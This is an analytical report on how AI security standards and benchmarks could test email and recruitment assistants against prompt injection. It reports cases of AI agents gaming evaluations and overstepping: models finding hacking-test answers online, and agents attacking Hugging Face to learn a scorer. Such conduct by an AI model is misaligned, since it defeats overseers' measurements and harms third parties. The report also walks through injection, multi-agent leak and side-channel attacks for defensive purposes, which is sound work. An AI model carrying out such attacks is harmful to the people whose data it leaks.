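ETSI has done this before for connected consumer devices, such as cameras and smart speakers. It has a baseline standard and a separate method, TS 103 701, for assessing devices against it. Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* reports the German Federal Office for Information Security's view that the method makes test results comparable. The standard addresses easily guessed passwords, among other weaknesses. An assessor can examine how the manufacturer sets each device's password and then try the obvious ones, and a second assessor who follows the same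 steps should reach the same answer.

For AI systems, the method would have to specify what the assessor examines or tries under each provision, and which results count as a pass. Logging is fairly easy to check, because the assessor can perform a known series of actions and look for them in the log. Permissions are harder, because the assessor first has to decide which permissions the product needs. The provision on withstanding attacks is harder still, and results would not be comparable if each assessor set their own pass mark.

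### Which controls would have stopped the theft

Version 1.0 of AISVS goes further than ETSI on agents. Beard's *OWASP AISVS 1.0* lists requirements for human approval of high-impact actions, authorisation for individual tools, a way to shut an agent down, and screening of MCP tool output before it reaches the model. Beard has a commercial interest in the standard's success because he works for LRQA, which sells security assessments. But these controls are directly relevant to the email attack.

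| Control | AISVS 1.0 | EN 304 223 | Effect on the email attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict what the assistant can open and do | Authorisation checks on agents and tools | "Shall" | Stops the theft if the folder or outside addresses are beyond the assistant's reach |
| Human approval for high-impact actions | Required | Human oversight is a "should" | Stops the theft if approval covers outside mail and the employee notices the address |
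| Screening for planted instructions | Required for results from MCP tools | "Shall" check inputs when designing the model | May catch the message, but the attacker can reword it |
| Logs of the assistant's actions | A chapter on monitoring and logging | "Shall" | Does not stop the theft, but can show what left and where it went |
| Regular replacement of credentials | Required | No specific provision | None |

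The effect of restricting access depends on who is using the assistant, though it looks like the most dependable of these. A company applying ETSI's provision would have no reason to let the assistant open the supplier negotiations folder for a marketing employee. But a purchasing manager works in that folder every day, so the assistant would need access to it on her behalf. The provision could then protect the folder only when the marketing employee is using the assistant, unless the company also limited where the assistant could send mail.

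An assessor also cannot add the controls up into a meaningful score. An assistant could meet 190 of AISVS's 191 requirements, or 99.5%, and lack only the authorisation check that would have stopped the theft. An assistant that missed ten requirements on training data might be much safer from this attack. A buyer needs to know which requirements a product failed, not just the percentage it met.

### Controls that are present but don't work

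The main objection to lists of controls is that a product can have every safeguard on the list and still be easy to attack. The clearest example is ETSI's provision 5.1.2-2, which requires Developers and System Operators to ensure that AI systems "are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks", as well as unexpected inputs and system failures. ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs, which includes the stranger's email. But the provision does not specify how many attacks a system must withstand, of what kind, or from whom.

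If the requirement is read strictly, one successful injection would breach it, and probably no application that lets a language model read outside text could conform. ETSI probably did not mean this, since it acknowledges elsewhere that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. If the requirement is read loosely, a supplier could conform by describing its defences in a design document, and almost every supplier would pass.

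Assessors would have to settle somewhere between the two. One might accept the email assistant because it has a filter for suspicious instructions and the supplier can explain how it works. Another might send fifty poisoned emails, see two of them succeed, and fail it. Both could use the text of the provision to justify their decisions, so a buyer who saw only the word "conforms" would not know which assessment the product had received.

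The objection is much stronger against some controls than others. If code blocks mail to outside addresses, an assessor who confirms that the block exists and covers every route has nearly confirmed that it works. A filter's value depends on how often it recognises attacks, which an assessor can't learn by finding the filter in the code. The same is true of training a model to ignore planted instructions. Human approval is somewhere in between, since an assessor can confirm that the assistant pauses for permission but not that a busy employee will read the address before approving the message.

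### Combining controls with tests

Supporters of control lists can reply that they never meant the lists to replace testing. Beard says that governance documents alone do not prove that controls work, and he wants companies to use AISVS to guide penetration tests, in which hired specialists attack a product. ETSI requires System Operators to test before deployment, and both Developers and System Operators to re-run evaluations on any released model they intend to use. The draft AISVS chapter on robustness calls for a suite of jailbreak attempts and other hostile prompts. However, none of these requirements defines what result counts as a pass.

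A buyer could make a vague requirement checkable by splitting it in two. For a company's email assistant, "withstand adversarial attacks" might become a rule that the send function refuses outside addresses unless the employee confirms them, and a limit on how often planted emails lead the model to attempt an unrelated search. The assessor would check the rule by inspection and a few trials. To check the limit, the assessor would run a test like AgentDojo on the assistant as the company has configured it, with its real permissions and filters. If none of 300 attacks chosen independently from a pool succeeded, the assessor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the attacks in that pool would work.

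Splitting the requirement this way works better than either method alone, because the inspection covers what the code guarantees and the test measures what depends on the model. The list also helps the assessor choose what to test. MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark would not have included a poisoned email to the assistant, but a requirement to control what reaches the model from its tools gives the assessor a reason to try one.

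The combination still has the test's weaknesses. The 1% applies only to attacks drawn from that pool, and a real attacker can write others. A stricter pass mark would not change that. The rule on outside addresses doesn't depend on the pool, because it holds even when an attack fools the model.

This is a reason to prioritize some controls over others. In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement of the 2026 list, Wilson advises organizations to assume that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and to put enforceable limits on what these systems can access, decide and do. A standard that followed this advice would require these limits for any agent that reads untrusted text, and would treat filters as useful additions, but not replacements.

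## The case for requiring designs that limit what a deceived model can do

A standard that requires enforceable limits does not depend on predicting the next attack. It could require that the email assistant be unable to do serious harm even when its model follows an attacker's instructions exactly. An assessor can judge this from the code and permissions around the model, so the verdict would still hold if an attacker wrote a more deceptive email.

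David C reaches a similar position through an older idea in computer security, the confused deputy. This is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. The stranger can't open the supplier negotiations folder, so he gets the assistant to open it. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls LLMs "inherently confusable" because they have no firm boundary between data and instructions.

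He therefore wants developers to focus on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system does regardless of the model's output. He is wary of filters that block known phrases and of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. He says a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for an LLM. SQL injection became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults. He fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build models into most of their software without planning for injection, which is a reason to write design rules into a standard early.

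One rule he quotes, from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X, is that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. After reading the stranger's message, the assistant could do only what the stranger could do, so it could not open company files. Taken literally, this rule would disable the assistant as soon as it opened an outside email. More detailed proposals try to keep the protection while still letting the assistant do some work.

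### Keeping outside text away from decisions

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text has less influence over its actions. In the action-selector pattern, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. A support chatbot that opens one of five help pages could work this way, and an attacker would gain very little by deceiving it.

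*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes the plan-then-execute pattern, in which the agent writes its entire plan before it reads any outside data, and the plan stays fixed. For the employee's morning summary, the plan would be to fetch the overnight mail, summarise it and display the result. The agent reads the stranger's hidden paragraph only after the plan is final, so the paragraph cannot add a search for the folder.

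The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate model call. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use the example of looking for invoices among a set of files. Each call reads one file and returns only yes or no. Code can check that the answer has the permitted form before an agent with tools receives it. A malicious file could make the model answer wrongly, but it could not pass the agent an instruction to email the other files to someone.

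### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) leaves the internal design to the developer but allows an agent at most two of three abilities within a session: processing untrustworthy input, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing anything or communicating externally. The limit applies until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three abilities, the agent must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The rule resembles Willison's trifecta, but it also covers agents that can alter or delete things without sending anything out.

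Meta applies the rule to an email bot and gives three ways to comply. The bot could read mail only from trusted senders, work without private data, or send mail only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft. Working without private data would make an office email assistant nearly useless. Limiting the bot to trusted senders protects it less than it seems to, because a colleague might forward the stranger's message, and the hidden paragraph would then come from a trusted address. The remaining option, restricting what the bot sends, is much the same as the rule on outside addresses that an assessor could already check in the code.

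The rule is simple enough for a buyer to apply in a meeting, but an assessor would need definitions of "trustworthy" and "sensitive". Meta also allows an agent to change its combination partway through a session. For example, it might browse the internet, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The assessor would have to confirm that the agent cannot regain that ability.

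### CaMeL on the email assistant

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, lets an agent read untrusted text, use private data and send messages in the same task. It builds on Willison's 2023 dual LLM pattern, which uses one model to plan and another to read untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains and extends the mechanism.

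Suppose the purchasing manager asks the assistant to send the agreed terms to a supplier's new contact, whose address is somewhere in the overnight mail. The planning model sees her request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which might look like this:

```
messages = read_inbox(since="yesterday")
address  = ask_quarantined_model("Find the new contact's address", messages)
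terms    = read_file("Supplier negotiations/terms")
send_message(to=address, body=terms)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. The second line passes the messages to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value. The stranger's paragraph may well deceive this model, but the program has no line that opens the rest of the folder, and nothing the model returns can add one.

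The quarantined model can still return the wrong address. If the stranger's email claims to come from the new contact, the program will try to send the stranger the terms as planned. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which this kind of separation is not enough on its own. Injected text makes the quarantined model quote private notes in a reply, and the fixed plan then sends the reply.

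CaMeL deals with this by attaching a tag to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. The address's tag shows that it came from the overnight mail, and the terms' tag allows only the purchasing team and approved suppliers to read them. Before the last line runs, the interpreter passes the proposed action and the tags to a policy, a short function that returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. If the policy denies any message whose recipient isn't allowed to read its contents, the stranger won't receive the terms, however convincing his email was. The same policy also blocks sending them to the real new contact until someone adds her to the approved list.

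Nikolaou and colleagues add a check before the program starts. Their software converts the plan into a map of all the steps it could take, and a model checker, a tool that searches such maps exhaustively, looks for a path that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planning model receives the path as feedback and tries again, before the assistant has opened or sent anything. The check can also enforce rules about a whole job, such as requiring the agent to eventually close any incident ticket it opens. CaMeL's own policies cannot easily express such rules because they check one action at a time. However, the software simplifies loops and may reject some safe plans.

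### When one agent calls another

Companies increasingly connect several agents, with one assigning work to the others. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a system is secure if every agent in it uses CaMeL. They built a system with a coordinating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, all running on GPT-5.2, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

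The coordinating and database agents kept to their plans. But the coordinating agent included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its request to the notification agent. That agent treats the coordinating agent as its user, so its planning model treated the whole request as trusted and added the email to its plan. The data leaked even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules.

Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels, a design they call multi-CaMeL. They compared the designs on an extension of AgentDojo:

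| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

A buyer looking only at these scores would see almost no difference between 0.2% and 0.0%. The attack on the applicant data shows why the difference matters, because someone who knows about the gap can target it. This supports examining designs as well as scores. It also casts doubt on the claim that examining a design is enough, because an assessor who approved the three agents one at a time would have approved a system that leaks.

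The researchers also ran CaMeL without data policies, so the results cover only attacks that change an agent's plan. A simple rule against emailing outside addresses would have blocked the theft of the applicants' details even after the plan changed.

CaMeL's tags can miss smaller leaks. Suppose the plan has the quarantined model compare a supplier's quote with the company's confidential price limit, then sends one of two standard replies depending on the result. Neither reply contains the limit, so neither carries its tag. But if the supplier's email can control how the model answers, the choice of reply can reveal whether the limit is above a particular figure. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* works through a similar case, and *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a related gap in CaMeL's tracking. One yes-or-no answer would rarely matter much, and *The LLMbda Calculus* notes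 that most systems of this type tolerate a leak of that size per run. But ten well-chosen answers can identify one price among 1,024, so an assessor should check how often an outsider can trigger the same plan.

### What the Agent Control Standard adds at run time

CaMeL is a way to build an agent, while the Agent Control Standard (ACS) specifies how separate software can control agents that different companies have built in different ways. At points called hooks, the agent's platform pauses and reports the next action to a program called the Guardian Agent, which can allow, deny, modify, ask about or defer it.

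Version 0.1.0 defines 16 of these hooks. Every conforming platform must have hooks for the start and end of a session, the message or event that triggers the agent, each tool request, each tool result, and the agent's reply. When the deceived email assistant tries to send the folder, the platform would report the tool and the address to the guardian before sending anything. OWASP's *Supported hooks*, which describes a similar system called AOS, says that the platform must not run the tool after a denial and must run it with the changed inputs after a modification.

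With the Agent Control Standard (ACS), a company could write one rule about outside mail and apply it to agents from several suppliers. Fogel, whose employer Pillar Security helped found ACS, says that security companies otherwise build controls into their own products, and that those controls cannot follow an agent from one product to the next. The ACS launch announcement goes further and presents the standard as the technical layer that laws and governance frameworks leave unspecified.

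But ACS does not contain the rule. A supplier could implement every required hook, connect a guardian that allows everything, and still conform. The origin labels that a CaMeL-style policy needs are in an optional module. The mandatory core requires a log that links each entry to the previous one by a hash, which makes later tampering detectable. However, the hash covers the full content of each request only if the supplier adds another module. A buyer would need to know which modules the assistant uses and, above all, what the guardian denies.

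### A requirement an assessor could verify

A design requirement for the email assistant might read:

> Once an agent has received text from outside the organisation, code outside the model must stop the agent from sending restricted data to any recipient the user has not named or confirmed, whatever the model outputs.

The company would first have to list its restricted data. The assessor would then look for every route by which that data could leave. An agent can send text to an outsider through the send function, but also through a calendar invitation or a web request. In Meta's example, a travel assistant may open only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones it has composed itself, because a deceived agent could write private data into the address.

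Next, the assessor would replace the model with a script that issues the attacker's commands directly. The script would search for the folder, open it and try to send it to an outside address by each route. Because the test assumes the attacker has deceived the model completely, the assessor doesn't need any skill at writing injections. If the code blocks the script's commands, it will also block the same commands from a model, whatever email prompted them.

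The script should also test whether the restriction follows the data or only the original file, using steps such as renaming the file, copying a paragraph into a new document, or passing the contents to another agent. The assessor would then switch off the software that decides whether to allow sending and check that sending stops. Finally, ordinary code should produce the confirmation screen and show the actual recipient and contents, because a deceived model can describe the attacker as "your supplier" if it writes the description itself.

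A pass would still depend on the assessor finding every route, and one overlooked web request could defeat the protection. But an assessor can search the assistant's code and tools for routes, while nobody can check every possible email. The standard should also require the supplier to report how many ordinary tasks the assistant completes with the restriction in place.

### The work these designs rule out

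Some useful jobs depend on following instructions in outside text. For example, the manager might ask the assistant to handle her suppliers' overnight requests. CaMeL's planning model has no access to the mail, so it can't plan the steps those requests require. If the developer let the suppliers' requests determine the steps, the stranger's request could too. Meta admits that some popular uses will be hard to fit within its rule, such as background agents, for which stopping for approval is disruptive.

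For other jobs, the evidence on loss of usefulness is fairly encouraging. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe CaMeL's loss on AgentDojo as comparatively modest. In their own tests on five models, multi-CaMeL reduced usefulness less as the models became more capable, and only a little with the strongest. That makes sense if much of the loss comes from badly written plans, which better models should write less often. But better planning won't help when the plan depends on information in a message the planner must not read.

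Proponents can reply that developers should match the design to the job, as Beurer-Kellner and colleagues do. The assistant could list what the suppliers want, and the manager could choose which requests to turn into tasks. Each task would then start from her instruction. This would be less convenient for her, but David C would say that a company that can accept neither the inconvenience nor the risk should not use an LLM for that job.

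### Badly written policies and careless approvals

A policy can be wrong even if the interpreter enforces it perfectly. Suppose the policy allows email to anyone in the company's address book, and the assistant automatically adds every sender to that book. The stranger then becomes an approved recipient by sending the malicious email. CaMeL also trusts whatever the user types, so if the manager pastes the stranger's email into her request, its text goes straight to the planning model.

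Developers also deliberately weaken these rules to keep a product usable. *The LLMbda Calculus* says reviewers must scrutinise these exceptions, which are a strong reason for a standard to require suppliers to disclose every one. The proponents' best reply is that a policy is usually short enough for a person to read. Once a reviewer spots the problem with the address book, the developer can permanently block that route, whereas a filter that has learned to recognise one malicious email may miss the next version.

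Human approval is harder to defend because, as Meta acknowledges, users may confirm a warning without reading it. A well-written policy can reduce the number of requests by requiring approval only when restricted data is about to go to a new recipient. Meta plans to research AI "oversight agents" that could take over some approvals, but an attacker might deceive those models as well.

### Harm from false text

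The stranger can do harm without making the assistant take any action. He could plant a paragraph that puts a false notice of a supplier's new bank details in the summary, and the manager might then pay him herself. The assistant would have broken no rule about tools, recipients or private data, because it only showed a summary to the person who asked for it. OWASP's *Supported hooks* includes an example in which an email assistant reads a message about a new sign-in to a Google account and decides to text its user an urgent alert. If that message were forged, the alert would make it more believable, and a guardian that checked only the recipient would allow the text.

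Meta excludes misinformation in an agent's reply from its rule and counts it among the less serious results of prompt injection. That may be reasonable for a summary of routine mail, but it is wrong for the recruiter's system that scores CVs. The system's purpose is to produce a judgement, so a candidate who gets a false score has achieved everything he wanted, even if the system used no tools.

Such designs can offer partial protection. The assistant could show the original message beside any claim about a payment and take the sender's address from the mail system rather than the model. The recruiter could use the map-reduce pattern, giving each CV to a separate model call that returns only a number. A candidate could still use hidden text to inflate his own score, but could not lower anyone else's. The recruiter would therefore still need to test how often hidden text changes a score.

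## Whether fixed tests can measure resistance to attackers who adapt

Suppose the recruiter buys a benchmark of 1,000 CVs, each with a different hidden instruction to give it a high score, and none of the instructions changes a score. The result measures how well the average attack in the collection works, but a candidate who wants the job will use the best attack he can find or write.

If p(a) is the chance that attack *a* works on her system, the benchmark estimates

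average of p(a) over the attacks in the benchmark

but her security depends on

highest p(a) among all the attacks a candidate could come up with

The first number can be close to zero while the second is close to one. Supporters of benchmarks can accept this and still disagree with critics about whether the average is a useful guide to the worst case.

### What 1,000 failed attacks leave open

Even if candidates could only use attacks like those in the benchmark, the system could still have a serious weakness after 1,000 attacks failed. If each attack had a 0.3% chance of working, all 1,000 would fail about 5% of the time, because 0.997^1000 is about 0.05. The recruiter can therefore be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 0.3%.

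Now suppose the attackers get 1,000 tries of their own. At a success rate of 0.3%, the chance that at least one try works is

1 − 0.997^1000 ≈ 0.95

By the same calculation, however many clean tests the recruiter runs, she cannot rule out a 95% chance that attackers will succeed at least once if they get as many tries as she ran tests. To be equally confident that their chance was no more than 5%, she would need about 58 clean tests for every try they get, or about 58,000 for 1,000 tries. Attackers could get that many tries if 1,000 candidates each sent her a CV, and anyone who can buy the same product can practise on it privately.

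The 0.3% is the highest rate consistent with her result, and the true rate could be zero. But the calculation also assumes that real attacks are drawn at random from the same pool as the test attacks. That is much harder to defend, because an attacker tries something, looks at what happened and rewrites it. If all 1,000 hidden lines are orders to the model to give top marks, a filter that recognises orders will stop every one. A candidate who words his line as an ordinary reference might get past that filter every time, and testing another 58,000 orders would not reveal the problem.

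Attackers can also go beyond prompts. OpenAI credits CAISI with finding vulnerabilities by chaining several exploits, using methods from both conventional cybersecurity and machine learning. A benchmark containing only prompts would not include such an attack.

### Attacks written for one system

CAISI's January 2025 experiment is the simplest demonstration that fixed tests can understate the risk from attackers who adapt, although the model it used, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is now old. The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK government's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, using a random selection of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks they had not used to develop it.

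Testing on tasks that had been set aside showed that the red-teamers had found a weakness in the model rather than a trick that suited only a few tasks. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, banking and Slack settings, so an attacker might not need to know much about a particular workplace. The model had resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor had, and a buyer who saw only the fixed test results could easily have mistaken that improvement for general resistance.

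*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. In every attack, the attacker proposed some text, tried it on the defended system, scored how close it came to succeeding, and used the best attempts to write the next batch. Software ran this loop in some tests, and people ran it in others. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack method they thought most likely to work.

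| Kind of defence | Intended effect | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added prompting (three defences) | Keeps the model to its trusted instructions by marking, repeating or strengthening them | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks (three) | Teaches the model to resist similar attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filters (four) | Detect signs of an attack in text entering or leaving the model | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
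| Hidden checks (two) | Catch an attack with a test the attacker doesn't know about | Every attempt for one, 95% for the other |

These figures do not predict how often an outsider with only an email account would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their software ample computing power and, after each attempt against a filter, the filter's own confidence score. But secrecy gave one of the hidden checks only limited protection, since the software beat it 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

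Two of the prompting defences had held the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to about 1%, but adaptive attacks then beat both more than 95% of the time. A buyer could not tell from a near-zero score on the fixed test whether a defence was strong or whether nobody had yet tried to break it. The researchers still think filters are worth having against unsophisticated attackers, which is a fair reading of the fixed-test results.

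None of the twelve defences was a design like CaMeL, which limits what a deceived model can do. The study is therefore evidence against using fixed tests to certify filters and models trained to resist attacks, but it does not weaken the case for enforceable limits.

A standard that replaced fixed prompts with attacking software would be a better test, but it would still miss attacks that people can find. The study also had more than 500 human participants. When the researchers compared people with the search software on a selection of scenarios, the software succeeded in 69% of them and the people collectively succeeded in all of them.

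### What hundreds of attackers found

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to attack an LLM email assistant. Over two phases, 839 people made 461,640 attempts to plant an email that would make the assistant send a message. To succeed, the email had to reach the model, get past the defences and make the model produce a correctly formed command. Contestants knew which defences they faced but could not see the model's replies.

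Some defences make a considerable difference even against attackers who adapt. In the contest, some 29,000 of about 208,000 distinct prompts triggered the command, but only about 3,000 did so without the defences catching them. Contestants had fewer successes in the second phase, after the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that combining defences also made success much rarer.

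Meta SecAlign, which Meta trained specifically to resist prompt injection, had kept attack success rates below 5% on earlier benchmarks. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from the contest on it, 32% succeeded. Its developers had reported a 2% success rate on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, while Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with their own search for attacks. The 2% figure alone would have given readers very little idea of the risk, although the three results aren't directly comparable because the tasks differed.

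Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a second contest, which compared more models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran it with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers, and CAISI helped with the analysis. In three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios involving office tools, coding and control of a computer screen. To succeed, an attack had to cause a specified harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply. In one scenario, the attack had to make the agent mark an urgent contract email as read and leave it out of the user's summary.

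Contestants broke every model, and 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 8.5%. Developers have since replaced these models, but the results show how an average can mislead. Contestants found at least one working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards its result, yet a buyer might take 0.5% to mean that the model was nearly safe in all of them.

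Successes also accumulated roughly in proportion to attempts, for both strong and weak models. If contestants had been running out of ideas, the success rate should have fallen as the contest went on, so they would probably have found more successful attacks in a longer contest.

An earlier competition had a similar gap between its average and best attacks. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, red-teamers made 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models, and just over 60,000 (about 3%) succeeded. The organisers then used the data to build a benchmark on which attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against every agent they tested.

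Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their rates as forecasts. Their contestants could read the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action to cause, whereas the stranger would have to guess what tools the email assistant had. But the contest was also easier on the models in one way, because contestants couldn't adapt an attack over several turns of conversation. Some of the sponsoring companies had models in the contest, but this is less of a concern because the organisers hid which model contestants were attacking.

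The researchers also replayed 2,679 successful attacks across all the models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. A strong model will therefore tend to get an excellent score on a benchmark built from attacks on weak models, even if a skilled attacker could break it.

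### When the grader is wrong

Every attack success rate also depends on the person or program that decides which attacks succeeded. The grader for MLCommons' draft benchmark missed about a sixth of unsafe responses, and other graders miss far more. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared automated graders with the majority votes of human judges on 596 responses. A grader trained for the job found 97% of the responses that people had counted as harmful, but also flagged some that people had not. Three general-purpose chat models found between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. A supplier could therefore greatly improve its score by changing the grader, even if the product stayed the same.

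Adaptive testing can make this worse. Suppose a grader wrongly counts 2% of failed attacks as successes, and a tester keeps trying until the grader reports a success. After 100 failed attacks, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes an attack that samples many responses and needs only one success. It looked like the strongest of the attacks compared, but was the weakest after the researchers corrected for the grader's false alarms. They recommend collecting several apparent successes before accepting any. Timm and colleagues similarly count a jailbreak as universal only if it succeeds on more than three quarters of a domain's requests.

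An attack refined by trial and error may end up fooling the grader instead of the product, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand. This takes a lot of work, but it makes it harder for a supplier whose defence has failed to claim that the attacks only fooled the grader.

For many applications, testers can avoid most of the problem. Code can check whether the email assistant sent the folder, and it can compare the recruiter's score for a CV with and without the hidden line. Neither test needs a model to interpret a reply. In jailbreak tests, however, someone has to judge whether the text gives real help.

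### Leaked tests and systems that exploit them

A published test can end up in the training data of the systems it measures. *Gate AI* (2026), a security vendor's account of its own testing, states that well-known prompt injection collections are almost certainly in the training data of any modern detector built on a large model. The vendor includes its own product in this, which makes the admission more credible than most vendors' claims about benchmarks.

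*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) provides some evidence that filters score higher on test prompts that have leaked into their training data. It compared filters on 1,300 published prompts and 145 written for the study. Every filter did worse on the new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, which did best on the published prompts, fell from 91.0% accuracy to 33.8%. Leakage would explain these drops, but the new prompts may also have been harder, and the study can't fully separate the two explanations.

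Patching widely circulated jailbreaks is sensible maintenance, not cheating, but it raises a product's score on a public test by more than it raises its resistance to a new attack. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well because companies make such patches. Private or rotating tests reduce the problem, but they still rely on a list of attacks, so they do not remove the difference between an average attack and the best one.

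A capable agent may get its score in a way the tester never intended. CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, found that GPT-5 had solved three of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench by finding the answers online, and that o3 had solved one that way. NIST points out that such shortcuts make comparisons unfair because they penalise models that do the task as intended. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 700 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test in July 2026 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test's scorer worked.

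These tests measured hacking skill, where the agent gains by scoring well. They do not show that any model has behaved better in a prompt injection test because it recognised the test. But an assistant that learned to recognise AgentDojo's simulated office could refuse a planted instruction there and follow the same instruction in a real inbox. A tester could check for this by running some of the attacks in a copy of a customer's own system and comparing the success rates.

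### Rankings may still be right

Supporters of benchmarks can concede that a score estimates risk poorly and still defend it as a way to choose between products. A buyer has to pick an assistant, and it helps to know which ones are harder to attack even if none is secure.

The competition data support this reply. Dziemian and colleagues report that the ranking of the models stayed largely stable throughout the contest and did not seem to depend on how many people attacked each one. The Claude models also remained the most resistant when the researchers replayed old attacks. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents such comparisons as a way for users to learn the risks of models they might adopt. Timm and colleagues found close agreement between random and expert search, which also suggests that a low-effort test can find the right weak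 spots.

The models' order did change in places, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly the worst model in the live contest, but in the replay 45% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with 53% for Qwen3 VL and 51% for Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Someone who had only the replay would have picked the wrong model as the weakest. The replay was also an easy case for fixed tests, because its attacks came from the contest it was supposed to reproduce.

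A ranking can also depend on how testers handle doubtful cases. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran 26 small models through widely used safety tests. The graders marked many responses as ambiguous, often because they were irrelevant or incoherent. Counting the same responses in different but reasonable ways substantially changed the models' ranking. The problem is probably smaller for larger models, which write more coherent replies, but a confusing attack can draw an irrelevant or incoherent reply from any model.

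Ranking products also requires attack success rates that measure the same thing. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken careless use of these rates to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. They want testers to define what counts as success, what the attacker's goals are and what the attacker can do, and then to show that the test measures success as defined. If one supplier tries each attack once and another counts a success whenever any of 25 tries works, the first may report a lower rate even if its product is weaker.

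A fixed test run by one outside body is reasonable evidence that a product near the bottom of the ranking is less secure than one near the top. It is much weaker evidence for ranking two products that score 1% and 2%, particularly if one supplier has trained its model on similar attacks.

### Adding attackers who adapt

Benchmarks can use live contests instead of fixed prompts. Gray Swan has repeated its contest with current models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists five rounds in 2026, the latest in August. The report also describes a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents in the software that companies use to run them. That contest is closer to what a buyer of an email assistant needs than a test of the model alone.

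Supporters of benchmarks object that adaptive tests are hard to repeat. Maple and colleagues want results that different organisations can reproduce, which is difficult when the result depends on who is attacking. If a skilled team breaks one assistant in a day and a weaker team fails to break another in a week, the second assistant is not necessarily more secure. Nasr and colleagues' approach has this problem too, since they chose a different attack for each defence and say their figures cannot be used to compare defences.

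A standard can reduce the difficulty by fixing the conditions of the attack and leaving its content open. Some ratings for safes already work this way. They state how many minutes a safe withstood skilled people with specified tools, and do not tell those people where to drill. For the email assistant, a requirement might read:

> Three independent teams each spend 80 hours trying to make the assistant send restricted data to an outside address. Each team has its own copy of the assistant and a full description of its defences. The assistant fails if any team succeeds, and the supplier publishes the time and money each success took.

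Two groups of teams could still reach different results, so the supplier should not be the only one choosing the teams. A pass would mean only that three capable teams had failed to break the product under stated conditions. This is a narrower claim than "secure", but unlike a fixed test result, it is based on people's attempts to break this particular product. The supplier should also run a fixed set of attacks after every repair, since a repeatable test is good at detecting old weaknesses that have returned.

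### Measuring the cost of a break

The last sentence of that requirement reflects another reply from benchmark supporters, that tests can report the cost of a break instead of a pass rate, as Timm and colleagues' leaderboard does in dollars. Cost is easier to relate to a threat because a buyer can compare it with the value of what the assistant protects. A company might accept an assistant that takes $50,000 of effort to break if it handles restaurant bookings, but not if it handles bids worth millions.

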